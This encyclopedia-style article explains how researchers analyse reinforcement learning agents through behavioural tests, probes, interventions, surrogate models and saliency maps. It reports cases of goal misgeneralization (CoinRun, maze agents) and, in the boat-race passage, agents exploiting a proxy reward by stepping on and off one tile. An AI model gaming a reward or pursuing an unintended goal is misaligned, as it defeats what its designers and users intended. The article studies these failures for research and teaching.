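# Neural and behavioural analysis of reinforcement learning agents

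## Reinforcement learning agents and what can be recorded from them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring it a numerical reward. Researchers have used it to build programs that play board games and video games, control robots and navigate simulated worlds. Neural and behavioural analysis is the study of how a trained system earns its reward. Researchers put the system in controlled situations and record what it does. They also measure, and sometimes alter, the activity of the neural network that chooses its actions. The methods come partly from interpretability research, which is the study of the inner workings of neural networks, and partly from neuroscience and ethology, the study of animal behaviour.

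Most evaluation in the field still consists of plotting reward over training. These curves show whether a system succeeds but give little insight into how, as Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*.

### The vocabulary, in one small gridworld

In a simple example, a mouse starts in the bottom-left square of a five-by-five grid, and a piece of cheese lies in the top-right square. The agent is the trained system that steers the mouse. The environment is everything else, including the grid, the cheese and the rules of movement. At each discrete timestep, the agent receives an observation (here a picture of the whole grid) and picks an action (up, down, left or right). The environment then moves the mouse and issues a reward, which is 1 if the mouse has reached the cheese and 0 otherwise. The episode ends when the mouse reaches the cheese, and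 a new one begins.

The agent's training aims at the return, which is the sum of all rewards from a given timestep onward. Later rewards usually count for less, by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

The shortest route to the cheese takes eight moves, and only the eighth brings any reward. With γ = 0.9, the return from the start is 0.9⁷, or about 0.48. A twelve-move route yields 0.9¹¹, or about 0.31. Discounting therefore favours the shorter route, even though the reward itself does not depend on speed.

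A policy, written π(a | o), is the rule that maps what the agent has observed to probabilities over actions. In the bottom-left square, a sensible policy might give "up" and "right" a probability of one half each. Many agents also compute a value estimate, which predicts the average return if the agent keeps following its current policy. For a mouse that always takes a shortest route, the correct value is 1 on a square next to the cheese, 0.9 one square farther away, and 0.48 at the start.

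Training begins with a nearly random policy. Many algorithms compare the return that followed an action with the value estimated beforehand, and make the action more probable if the return was higher. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm of this type, also limits how much one update can change the policy. An agent trained this way is model-free if it receives no simulator of its environment and training does not explicitly build one.

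In many tasks the agent observes only part of the environment. The foraging agent that Simmons-Edler and colleagues trained sees a 9 by 11 square window of a 96 by 96 square arena, so it needs some form of memory to return to food it passed earlier.

### Networks, activations and memory

A neural network produces the policy and the value estimate. It consists of layers of simple units, each of which takes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes the result through a fixed function. Training adjusts the weights. A unit's activation is the number it outputs for a given input. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) write the activations of layer l as a⁽ˡ⁾ = f⁽ˡ⁾(a⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾), where a⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾ is the output of the layer below and a⁽⁰⁾ is the network's input. The weights stay fixed once training stops, but the activations change with every new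 input.

Convolutional networks suit inputs that are images. They apply the same small set of weights at every position, and the resulting grid of activations is called a channel. A channel whose weights respond to the colour of cheese would show high activation where the cheese is, and that spot would move with the cheese. Weight sharing also leaves the experimenter fewer distinct units to study, because the rest are shifted copies. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) puts the reduction at 10,000-fold or more in the early layers of some image networks.

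Recurrent networks have memory because at each timestep they combine the new observation with their own activations from the previous timestep, hₜ = f(oₜ, hₜ₋₁). The vector h is called the recurrent state. In the foraging agent it contains 512 numbers, from which separate output layers compute the policy and the value estimate. If the mouse could see only a small part of its maze, any information about a piece of cheese that went out of view ten steps ago would have to be stored in the recurrent state.

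The third type, the transformer, divides its input into items, such as the squares of a chessboard, and keeps a vector of activations for each. Attention updates each vector with information from the others.

Experimenters identify a trained network by its training seed and checkpoint. The training seed is the random number that fixes a run's initial weights and its sample of experience. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at some moment during training. Agents with the same design but different seeds can differ a great deal at the same checkpoint. *Anchor-and-Harvest Curriculum* (2026) reports on agents trained to play Craftax, a survival game on a grid, with the same network design and the same sequence of training tasks. After 7,600 updates, the agent from one seed had defeated a warrior in 397 of the 697 episodes in which it entered the game's mines. Agents from two other seeds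 had done so in 0 of 470 and 2 of 1,305. Strictly, a finding from one agent applies only to that seed and checkpoint until someone repeats it on others.

### What an experimenter can record

At every timestep in the gridworld, an experimenter can save the observation, the action, the reward, the value estimate and the activation of every unit. They can also save the probabilities of the three actions the agent did not take, and facts about the environment that the observation leaves out. Simmons-Edler and colleagues logged the full recurrent state alongside over thirty variables per timestep, including the agent's position, its levels of food, water and energy, the distance to the nearest predator, and the entropy of the policy, which measures how evenly the policy spreads probability over the actions. In *Deep neuroethology of a virtual rodent*, Merel, Aldarondo and colleagues (2019) recorded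 the joint angles, forces, sensory inputs and recurrent activations of a simulated rat with 38 controllable degrees of freedom, over 25 trials of each of four tasks.

Neuroscientists can record from only some of an animal's neurons, for a limited number of stimuli, and they eventually lose access to the cells. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* notes that researchers studying an artificial network can record every unit without noise, return to the same unchanged units the next day, and inspect the strength of every connection. Different laboratories can also load the same file and study an identical network, which is not possible with a brain.

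Replay is just as useful. An experimenter who has saved the weights, the simulator state and the random numbers can reproduce an episode exactly, then run it again with one thing changed. An animal, by contrast, would remember the first trial during the second. The experimenter can also intervene anywhere in the network, for instance by setting a single activation to zero.

Full access has limits. Simmons-Edler and colleagues could not log the exact positions of all trees, rocks and lakes in their arena, which restricted what they could learn about navigation by landmarks. More generally, complete data do not amount to an explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) observe in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that researchers already know essentially all of a network's arithmetic and can repeat any experiment perfectly, but still do not understand how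 the system as a whole works.

An agent's action helps determine its next observation, so a small change to one activation can alter every input that follows. Image classifiers do not pose this problem, because the next picture does not depend on the previous label. An agent's decisions also unfold over time, and the activity behind a turn towards the cheese may begin many steps earlier.

### Equal reward, different strategies

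Suppose two agents train in the gridworld with the cheese always in the top-right corner. The cheese agent has learned to go to the cheese, while the corner agent has learned to go to the top-right corner and ignores the cheese. Both take the same route along the bottom row and up the right-hand column, and both earn a return of 0.48 in every episode, so their reward curves are identical. If the cheese is then moved to the top-left corner, the cheese agent goes straight up and reaches it in four moves, for a return of 0.73. The corner agent takes its old route to the top-right corner, which is now empty, and earns nothing.

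In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), researchers trained an agent on randomly generated mazes with the cheese always in the upper right corner. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) credits the idea for this setup to a 2019 proposal by Hubinger. When the researchers placed the cheese at random, the agent ignored it and went to the corner. An agent shows goal misgeneralization when, in new situations, it competently pursues a goal other than the one its designer intended. A trained network can also pursue several goals depending on the maze, as did the one in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), which was trained with the cheese anywhere in a 5-by-5 region at the top right.

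Training can leave an agent's goal ambiguous even when the possible goals don't coincide perfectly. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a gridworld with apples, which bring reward, and shields, which protect against monsters. In 25-step training episodes, monsters are almost always present, so an agent that always prefers shields does well, and so does one that prefers them only when monsters are present. The agent eats some apples and receives reward for them, while shields never bring reward directly. Training therefore provides the information needed to tell the goals apart, but an agent can score well without using it.

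In other cases, the difference is easy to see by watching the agents. Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026), in *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*, used a gridworld boat race in which an agent receives a proxy reward of +3 each time it enters an arrow tile clockwise, while the designer wants it to progress around the track. They trained ten agents on true progress, and all ten followed the track. They then changed each network's weights in small steps to move its choice of actions away from the original while preserving the proxy reward. Three of the ten ended up stepping on and off a single arrow tile and made no net progress. The result shows that such policies lie close to a well-behaved one. It does not show how often ordinary training would produce them, because the search was built to find them.

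Huang and colleagues trace the problem to the training signal. In supervised learning, which most image classifiers use, every example comes with its correct output. A reward is a single number that rarely specifies which sequence of actions should earn it. Even systems with almost nothing in common internally can get similar scores. *The Animal-AI Environment* (2023) compared Dreamer-v3, a learning agent that worked from pixels, with a hand-written rule that steered towards food using simulated lines of sight. Their scores on a foraging task did not differ significantly over 100 episodes.

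### Four claims and the evidence each one needs

"The agent represents the cheese and plans a route to it" is a stronger claim than "the agent goes to the cheese", but the two are easy to conflate. Moving from the weaker to the stronger involves four claims, each stronger than the last: the agent does X, its activations encode X, it uses X, and it computes its action by algorithm Y. The distinctions among the last three follow *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which separates information present in a network from information the network uses, and evidence that a component matters from evidence of what it does.

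To check a claim about what the agent does, researchers need a behavioural test, which changes the environment and records the agent's response. The test must distinguish between rival descriptions of the agent. For example, moving the cheese distinguishes an agent that seeks the cheese from one that goes to the corner. More episodes with the cheese in its usual place would not, because both agents would behave the same way.

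To show that activations encode the position of the cheese, a researcher trains a probe, a small classifier or regression that predicts the position from the activations. The position counts as decodable if the probe succeeds on episodes it was not fitted to and beats a baseline, the result that a simpler explanation would produce. This does not show that the agent uses the position. A probe would probably succeed on the corner agent too, because the cheese is in the picture that agent receives, so its early layers are likely to carry the position whether or not anything later depends on it. *Use and usability* (2026) makes the corresponding point about brains, where information that never becomes available to the rest of the system has no role in producing behaviour.

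Showing that an agent uses the encoded information requires an intervention. The researcher changes the activations so that they encode a different square, leaves the observation unchanged, and checks whether the mouse changes course. This compares π(a | o) with π(a | o, do(h := h′)), where "do" marks a value that the researcher has imposed. The cheese agent should head for the new square, while the corner agent should continue as before. Joshi and colleagues stress that a correlation, however strong, does not justify a claim about use, and that a successful intervention supports the claim only under the conditions tested.

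Even then, the agent's algorithm remains unknown. One cheese agent might compare the mouse's row and column with those of the cheese and step to shrink the difference. Another might work outwards from the cheese, assign every square its distance, and step to the neighbour with the lowest number. On an open grid the two can make identical moves, and both respond when an experimenter shifts the encoded position of the cheese. But only the second computes distances for squares the mouse is not on. In that agent, raising the distance stored for one neighbouring square should steer the mouse away from that square while the encoded position of the cheese stays the same. Hu and colleagues recommend this kind of test, in which the experimenter states the operation a component is supposed to perform, then predicts which later quantities should change, when they should change, and which should not.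 Ayonrinde and Jaburi set a similar standard, under which the steps of an explanation must match the network's intermediate activations as well as its outputs.

The claim that an agent plans is of this fourth kind. Planning means choosing actions by forming candidate action sequences and evaluating their predicted consequences. An agent can take an efficient route, encode its destination and use that information without planning.

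## Behavioural tests and what they reveal about goals and strategies

A behavioural test needs two hypotheses about what the agent does that fit its training record equally well, and a single change to the environment under which they predict different behaviour. Moving the cheese was such a change for the cheese agent and the corner agent. The test also needs a chance baseline, which is how often the predicted behaviour would occur if the hypothesis being tested were false, because a mouse that ignores cheese will still reach it sometimes.

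*A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates changes to an environment's starting state, rules of movement, reward and observations, and gives a gridworld example of each. In these examples, the agent starts on the right-hand side instead of the bottom, previously still obstacles move one cell per step, the rewards take new values, or the agent's view shifts by one cell along both axes. Moving the start shows whether an agent has memorised a sequence of moves, since that sequence would now lead somewhere else. Changing only the reward usually reveals little about a trained agent, because its weights no longer change and many agents never observe the reward.

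### CoinRun and the maze

CoinRun is a platform game from Procgen, a suite of games with randomly generated levels. The agent starts at the left and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin, which is worth 10 and is the only source of reward. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* trained agents on levels with varying layouts but with the coin always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The paper then tested them on levels with the coin at a random accessible place. The agents still dodged the hazards but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

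The maze experiment from the previous section has the same design. During training, the researchers fixed the position of the cheese but generated a new maze for every episode, so the agent had to learn to navigate unfamiliar mazes but never had to look for the cheese. At test, they changed only the cheese placement, making it random as in the original Procgen maze.

The test is informative about the agents' goals only because they stayed competent. If they had fallen into pits once the coin moved, it would have shown a failure of capability instead. The researchers also tried to formalise this distinction by comparing the probability of a path if the agent were pursuing some reward with its probability if the agent were following an arbitrary rule of behaviour. In a small gridworld, this method gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent that reliably went to the goal's old location was goal-directed.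 The probability was 0.07 for an agent that had memorised one route and got stuck when its starting point moved. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, so in practice researchers judge competence by watching the agents.

The proxy goal does not have to match the intended one perfectly during training. In another of their tasks, the agent collects keys and uses each one to open a chest, but is rewarded only for opening chests. The training mazes held twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless.

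A behavioural test can distinguish between two possible goals only if they predict different behaviour in that test. The CoinRun result is evidence against "go to the coin", but it fits both "go right" and "go to the wall at the end". To distinguish between these, the researchers made the end wall permeable. The agent passed through it and continued right all 114 times it got there, which favours "go right". However, the agent's value estimate was highest just before the wall, where the coin had been in training, and the presence of a visible coin made no discernible difference to the estimate. The policy and the value estimate depended on different features of the level, so an experimenter who inferred the agent's goal from its value estimate would have predicted the wrong behaviour.

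### What the agent would score by accident

In the paper *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment, training an agent on 100,000 levels with the coin at the right and then testing it on 50,000 levels with the coin placed at random. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels. Taken alone, this figure looks like evidence that the agent wanted the coin at least some of the time.

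Armstrong and colleagues compared the trained agent with an untrained one that switched at random between moving right, jumping right, and moving down and right. The untrained agent got the coin in 55.50% of levels, because a CoinRun level is a corridor and anything that travels along it will bump into many of the coins. That leaves only 3.63 percentage points of the trained agent's score that its preferences could explain. With 50,000 levels, the standard error on that score is about 0.2 points, so the gap is unlikely to be luck. But the trained agent also avoids monsters and lava, and an agent that survives longer passes more coins. Armstrong and colleagues consider this a plausible explanation of the whole difference.

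They then looked at individual episodes. In one, the agent jumps endlessly against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it. Episodes like this are stronger evidence about the agent's goal than episodes where it collects the coin. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent that seeks coins would collect 95% of them and one that runs right would collect 55%. The coin-seeking agent is then only 1.7 times as likely to collect a given coin (0.95/0.55), while the agent that runs right is nine times as likely to miss it (0.45/0.05).

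The choice of baseline also matters. The original study used a different one, measuring how often an agent would run into the coin if the coin were invisible. This is the better control for a question about goals because it removes the coin's influence without changing the agent's skill, whereas the random right-mover lacks that skill too. The original agents missed the coin slightly less often than they would have if it were invisible, which suggests that it influenced them somewhat.

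The choice of baseline can also make an improvement look larger. Armstrong and colleagues were promoting a proprietary method called ACE, which gave the agent further training on the test levels without reward, plus one human choice between two candidate goals. The ACE agent got 71.70% of the coins, beating the random right-mover by 16.20 percentage points, while the standard agent beat the right-mover by 3.63. They compare these two margins and describe the result as a more than fourfold improvement, but the ACE agent collected only about a fifth more coins than the standard agent.

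### Tests with a known best answer

For some tasks, theorists have worked out the best possible behaviour, so the experimenter can measure how far the agent departs from it and in which direction. One such task is patch foraging. An animal feeds in a patch, such as a bush, where food becomes scarcer the longer it stays. Other patches are fresh, but the animal eats nothing while travelling to them. According to the marginal value theorem, which the ecologist Eric Charnov published in 1976, the animal should leave when the patch's current rate of reward falls below the average rate for the whole environment, including travel time.

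Wispinski, Butcher and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive patch foraging in deep reinforcement learning agents*, built a simulated world with two patches. The reward on the nth step in a patch was r(n) = N₀e^(−λn), with N₀ = 1/30 and λ = 0.01, and each patch refilled when the agent entered the other. If an agent stays n steps and then travels for T steps, its average reward per step is approximately

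R(n) = (N₀/λ)(1 − e^(−λn)) / (n + T).

The best time to leave is when r(n) has fallen to R(n). For a 50-step journey, this happens after about 86 steps in the patch, when both rates equal 0.0141. Leaving the patch after 50 steps would lower the average to 0.0131, and staying for 150 would lower it to 0.0129. If the journey takes 100 steps, the average for the environment is lower and the best stay rises to about 115 steps.

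Wispinski and colleagues trained twelve recurrent agents, three at each of four discount settings, and tested them with two patches placed 6, 8, 10 or 12 metres apart. Like foraging animals, the agents stayed longer in a patch when the other was farther away, by 9.6 steps for each extra metre. On average, they stayed 15.8 steps longer than is optimal under the marginal value theorem.

The theorem, however, gives the optimum for maximising the long-run average reward rate, while the agents were trained to maximise discounted return. Discounting lowers the value of food in a distant patch relative to food available now, so it favours staying longer. Wispinski and colleagues computed a new optimum for each discount setting by simulating the choice between staying one more step and leaving immediately. The agents overstayed this optimum by only 0.9 steps (standard error 2.8), so most of their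 apparent overstaying came from comparing them with an optimum that ignored discounting.

The average was nearly perfect because errors at different distances cancelled out. The agents stayed significantly too long at 6 and 8 metres and left significantly too early at 12. These errors imply that the agents adjusted to distance less than they should have, as if biased towards the best leaving time for an intermediate distance. Testing only one distance or reporting only the average would have missed this pattern.

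### Tests borrowed from animal cognition

Few tasks have a known optimum. Comparative psychologists, who study the abilities of different species, have long designed tests without one, and *The Animal-AI Environment* recreates their experiments in a simulated arena. Its testbed has 900 tasks in ten levels, each aimed at a different ability. In a typical test of object permanence, the ability to keep track of things that are out of sight, the agent cannot move while a green sphere drops behind a wall, and must then find it. How often an agent would pass such a test by chance is hard to calculate, so the researchers measured it with an agent that acts at random.

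The 2025 version of the paper compares several systems with this baseline. An agent trained with a standard form of PPO did not do significantly better than random. Dreamer-v3, which learns a model of its environment, beat chance on four of the ten levels. Children aged 6 to 10, who played a sample of the tasks, did best overall. The paper describes them as 47 times more likely to pass than chance, but 47 is a ratio of odds, not probabilities. The first level tests food retrieval in an open arena, and in the fitted model the random agent passes a task there about 4.6% of the time, or with odds of 0.048. Multiplying those odds by 47 gives a pass rate of about 70%, which is about fifteen times the random agent's.

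How each system was trained and developed matters as much as its score. PPO and Dreamer-v3 trained on one variant of each of the 300 underlying tasks, and the researchers tested them on all three variants, including those used in training. The developers of the two best agents from a 2019 competition had no access to the testbed until their agents were finished, yet those agents did far better. Both used customised versions of PPO, so the standard PPO agent's failure reflects its network and training rather than a limit of the algorithm.

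The name of a test is also weak evidence about what it measures. One level, called Internal Modelling, consists of simpler tasks in which the lights go out for a while. The hand-written food-steering rule from the previous section was competitive on this level, so a rule with no learned model of the arena can do much of what the level requires. Psychologists have the same difficulty with animals, and they still disagree about how some animals and infants pass object permanence tests.

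### Timing an interval with and without a memory

In the earlier cases, a well-chosen change to the environment distinguished between rival explanations. Interval timing is harder to explain from behaviour, because agents that keep time in very different ways can respond similarly. In *Interval timing in deep reinforcement learning agents*, Deverett, Faulkner and colleagues adapted a task that neuroscientists use with primates. The agent looks at a simulated screen and acts by moving its gaze. A red cue flashes, followed 10 to 100 frames later by a yellow one. The agent then has to wait the same length of time before looking at a target.

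Two agents learned to reproduce time intervals they had seen, a task that seems to require memory. One had a recurrent network and reproduced the intervals almost perfectly. The other had a feedforward network, which carries nothing over from one timestep to the next. It learned more slowly and was less accurate, but its intervals still closely matched the ones it had seen. An experimenter who plotted only the average interval produced against the interval shown might well have concluded that both agents kept time internally.

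The feedforward agent tracked time by moving its gaze across the screen. After the red cue, its gaze followed a fixed path. When the yellow cue came, its gaze switched to a second path, which ended at the target and was longer if the gaze had moved farther along the first. The agent could see the position of its gaze, which carried the information about elapsed time that its network could not store. The recurrent agent kept its gaze near the starting point during the interval. Its recurrent state contained a counter. A summary of its activations rose until the yellow cue, then fell, and returned to its starting level at about the moment to respond.

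Behaviour distinguishes the two agents if the experimenter measures enough of it. The feedforward agent's responses were more widely spread than the recurrent agent's. It overestimated the shortest intervals, underestimated the longest, and did worse on intervals absent from training. The gaze paths were the most revealing, and were available only because Deverett and colleagues had recorded every movement as well as the final answer. A more direct test would hold the gaze still during the interval, which should ruin the feedforward agent's timing and leave the recurrent agent's largely intact.

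In this task, the agent's resemblance to animals was a poor guide to its strategy. The feedforward agent, which had no memory, made errors like those of humans and other primates, and a standard psychological model of human timing fitted them approximately. That model assumes a noisy internal measurement of the interval, but this agent had no internal state to hold one. Deverett and colleagues note a possible parallel in rats, which in one experiment learned to time an interval by performing a fixed routine of movements that lasted about as long.

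### Surrogate models fitted to behaviour

A researcher can record a large sample of an agent's behaviour and fit a surrogate model to it, instead of testing one hypothesis at a time. A surrogate model is a simpler, readable model that takes the same situations as the agent, or descriptions of them, and predicts what the agent will do.

Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues (2026) fitted logical rules to agents' recorded behaviour in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*. The user first chooses a vocabulary, which for a simulated warehouse includes the direction and distance of shelves, delivery points and other agents. A program then searches for the shortest set of rules in that vocabulary that accounts for the action recorded in each situation. One rule it found for a warehouse agent amounts to moving forward if the agent is carrying nothing and a shelf due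 for delivery is at most one cell to the north. Another amounts to turning right if the agent is carrying a shelf due for delivery and there is a delivery point to the east.

The rules describe the agents poorly, although they are easy to read and sound sensible. Veronese and colleagues found that, at the end of training, the rules yielded the action the agent took almost 30% of the time. A uniformly random guess among the four available actions would have matched 25% of the time. The measure is also lenient, since it does not penalise rules that recommend other actions in the same situation. The rules for loading a shelf did much better than those for moving, and they still did well in larger warehouses, where agreement generally fell. Readers could reasonably rely on the loading rules but not on the others.

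*CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026) fits a graph of causes and effects using features that people can interpret, such as the number of units of each type in a strategy game. It estimates how a change in one feature would alter the next change in another, with the remaining features held fixed, and draws an arrow from the first to the second if at least 97.5% of the estimated effects have the same sign. It checks the graph by predicting the agent's action from the features with arrows into that action, and comparing the accuracy with that of two simpler surrogate models.

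| Environment | Linear model | Decision tree | Causal graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole (balancing a pole) | 88.5% | 94.1% | 91.4% |
| LunarLander (landing a craft) | 81.3% | 85.1% | 88.7% |
| PongDuel (two-player Pong) | 81.5% | 88.3% | 90.2% |
| MicroRTS-Lite (strategy game) | 75.3% | 80.3% | 86.0% |

The causal graph predicted best in three of the four environments, by margins of 1.9 to 5.7 points over the decision tree. Zhang and colleagues intend the graph to be faithful to the policy's behaviour over the trajectories they collected, and do not present it as a reconstruction of the agent's internal computation. An arrow from "number of barracks" to "number of light units" does not mean that the network represents barracks or uses their number to choose actions. Some arrows may reflect the game's rules as much as the agent's policy, since in this game only barracks can produce light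 units.

An equally important limit is that the surrogate's accuracy is measured only over the collected trajectories. If a surrogate were fitted to the mouse in the gridworld while the cheese was always in the top-right corner, "go towards the cheese" and "go towards the top-right corner" would both predict every move. The choice between them would then depend on something unrelated to the agent, such as brevity. Even with 100% accuracy, the surrogate could be wrong about what happens when the cheese moves. Behavioural tests are therefore still needed, because the surrogate's data must include situations in which the two rules predict different moves.

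Training the readable model as the policy itself avoids the gap between surrogate and agent. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) does this with decision trees and presents goal misgeneralization as a case study, in a gridworld where the goal is always in the top right corner and the lava never moves. Because the tree chooses the actions, reading it shows the agent's actual rule. This approach does not help with an agent that already exists as a neural network.

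### How far behaviour can narrow the field

A sceptic can argue that no amount of behaviour settles how an agent works, because more than one mechanism could pass any finite set of tests. In patch foraging, for example, primates and an agent studied by Wispinski and colleagues both stayed longer in a patch when the patches were farther apart, but they seem to have done so by partly different means. The agent's internal activity rose during each stay, much as activity does in the brains of foraging primates. When the patches were farther apart, activity rose to a higher level before either the agent or the primates left, but it rose more slowly only in the primates.

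Behaviour can leave an agent's goal ambiguous in two ways, and experiments can resolve only one of them. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* takes this distinction from inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer a reward function from behaviour. In the first case, two goals produce the same behaviour only in the situations tried so far. "Go right" and "go to the wall" were ambiguous in this way until the wall became permeable. In the second case, two goals produce the same behaviour in every possible situation, as when one reward function is double the other. No test can separate these goals, but predicting what the agent will do doesn't require separating them.

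Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, provide some evidence that a moderate number of tests can predict an agent's behaviour in untested situations. They trained 108 agents to find objects of a particular colour and shape in small mazes. They then gave each agent a choice between two objects, covering all 276 pairs of 24 objects, with 100 episodes per pair. Training had never required the agents to rank objects, so their choices could have been erratic. For each agent, Brown and Young assigned every object a single score, with the probability of choosing A over B depending only on the difference between their scores. When fitted to three quarters of the pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Each agent's 24 scores therefore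 capture most of what 276 separate tests would show.

The scores summarise the agents' preferences but do not show how the network produces them. An agent might recognise both objects, assign each a value and move towards the one with the higher value. Some colours and shapes might equally drive its movement more strongly than others, without the network comparing the objects. Some versions of these two agents would choose differently in mazes with three objects, or with one object hidden, so a further behavioural test could distinguish them. Others would make the same choices in every maze and could be distinguished only by examining their activations.

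## Attribution maps and unlabelled activation patterns as exploratory methods

An agent's network produces hundreds or thousands of unlabelled activations per timestep. Exploratory methods condense these activations, or the network's responses to small changes in its input, into a picture that a person can read. These methods suggest hypotheses about how the agent works but do not test them, because most of the pictures fit several explanations equally well.

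### Two ways to compute an attribution map

An attribution map, often called a saliency map, marks the parts of an observation that affect the agent's output. In the gradient version, if f(x) is one output of the network for frame x, such as its score for moving up, the map's value at pixel i is the size of the derivative ∂f/∂xᵢ. This measures how quickly the output changes as the pixel gets slightly brighter. One backward pass through the network gives the derivatives for all pixels, so these maps take little computation. But they describe only the effects of tiny changes, and changing a frame along the gradient tends to produce frames that the game could never display.

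Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, found gradient maps of game-playing agents hard to interpret and proposed a perturbation version. Their method blurs one small patch of the screen and measures how much the policy's output changes. For a patch centred on pixel (i, j), the altered frame is

Φ(Iₜ, i, j) = Iₜ ⊙ (1 − M) + A ⊙ M

Here Iₜ is the current frame, A is a blurred copy of it, and ⊙ multiplies two images pixel by pixel. The mask M is near 1 at the centre of the patch and fades to 0 over several pixels, so only the patch loses detail. Blurring the ball in Pong makes its exact position uncertain without adding the sharp edges that a grey square would.

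The network's last layer gives each action a score, or logit, and a higher logit makes the action more probable. If u is the vector of logits, the saliency of the patch is

S(t, i, j) = ½ ‖u(I₁, …, Iₜ) − u(I₁, …, Iₜ₋₁, Φ(Iₜ, i, j))‖²

Suppose the logits for up, stay and down are 2, 1 and 0, and blurring the ball changes them all to 1. The differences are 1, 0 and −1, so S = ½(1 + 0 + 1) = 1. Repeating this every five pixels across an 80 by 80 frame takes 256 blurs and produces the map. Using the value estimate instead of the logits produces a second map, which often highlights different parts of the frame.

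S does not indicate which action became more likely, and it can be large even when the policy stays the same. Action probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so raising all three logits by 1 leaves every probability unchanged but gives S = 1.5.

It also blurs only the current frame, which complicates the paper's interpretation of its Pong agent. The agent beat the built-in opponent over 95% of the time, often with a shot the opponent could not return. As the ball approached, the map highlighted little except the agent's own paddle, leaving out even the ball. Greydanus and colleagues inferred that the agent was exploiting the game's determinism by executing a precise series of actions. But the agent's recurrent state could have carried the ball's position and speed from earlier, unblurred frames. Deflecting the ball in mid-flight would help to distinguish these explanations,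 because an agent following a fixed series of actions would miss it.

Greydanus and colleagues also tested their method on a case where they knew the answer. They added "hint pixels" to the top of the screen that revealed an expert's most probable action. They trained one set of networks to imitate the expert with these hints and a control set with random ones. They could not tell the two sets apart by watching them play, but the maps highlighted the hint pixels only for the networks trained with useful hints. In a survey of 31 students, the number who correctly picked the control agent as more robust rose from 11 to 18 after they saw the maps. All the students saw the plain videos first, so some of the improvement could have come from a second viewing.

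### Testing the claim behind a map

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, examined how researchers used attribution maps. They reviewed 90 papers and found 46 claims based on these maps, in 11 of the papers. In all 46, researchers interpreted the highlighted areas as the agent's focus, and in 40 they also explained its behaviour. They ran further experiments for only three claims. In one experiment, researchers placed an extra pellet next to a Ms. Pac-Man agent's usual route, and the agent did not eat it, which supported the claim that it had memorised the route. Other claims were hard to test, such as the claim that an agent playing Seaquest, a submarine game, noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy.

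Atrey and colleagues recommend that each claim state which objects are salient, what representation the agent has therefore learned, and what behaviour results. The experimenter then changes objects in the game, for example by moving an enemy, because editing pixels, for example by blurring a patch, can create images the game cannot produce. They did this with ToyBox, a reimplementation of Atari games that lets the experimenter set the game's state directly. They tested three claims on agents trained with a standard policy-learning algorithm, using gradient maps, blur maps and maps made by masking whole objects.

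In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks, and a good strategy is to dig a tunnel through the wall so that the ball bounces above the bricks. Attribution maps often highlight the tunnel, and researchers had concluded that agents aim at tunnels. Atrey and colleagues shifted the whole brick pattern sideways, including the tunnel. If the agent recognised tunnels wherever they were, the highlight should have moved with the tunnel and stayed about as strong. Instead, it weakened when the tunnel moved left and strengthened when it moved right. This is evidence against a general tunnel detector, but the experiment measured only the map and not where the agent sent the ball, so the agent might still have aimed at the moved tunnel.

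Their second experiment did measure performance. In Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's own figure, which suggested that the agent used the score to guide its route. They made the score reset at intervals, jump to random values, stay fixed or count down from 3,000. All four changes affected the agent's reward, usually because it died early, but the score's saliency stayed close to its original pattern. Across the three types of map, the correlation between the change in saliency and the change in reward never exceeded 0.29. The maps correctly indicated that the score affected the agent, but the strength of the highlight poorly predicted how much a given change would harm performance.

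The third claim was that Amidar agents watch for nearby enemies, because enemies seemed more salient when they were close. In 1,000 frames of play, the object maps showed no consistent relation between saliency and distance, while the blur maps showed weak negative correlations for all five enemies (−0.19 to −0.32). When the researchers changed the enemies' positions, the correlation remained statistically significant for only one enemy and was weaker (−0.13), so the apparent pattern was mostly not an effect of distance.

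Atrey and colleagues conclude that attribution maps are exploratory tools and cannot explain behaviour by themselves. Their study covers three claims about two games, which is too few to estimate how often maps mislead, but it shows that plausible interpretations of the maps can fail when tested.

### The defence, and attention over training

Defenders of the maps can cite the hint-pixel experiment and methods that score a map without interpreting it. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (2021) compares five perturbation methods by checking whether the map depends on the network's learned weights and whether degrading the highlighted pixels harms the network's output more than degrading other pixels. A map that passes both checks is faithful to the network's sensitivity to pixels, but a claim about what the agent is doing with those pixels, such as aiming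 at the tunnel, still needs a test.

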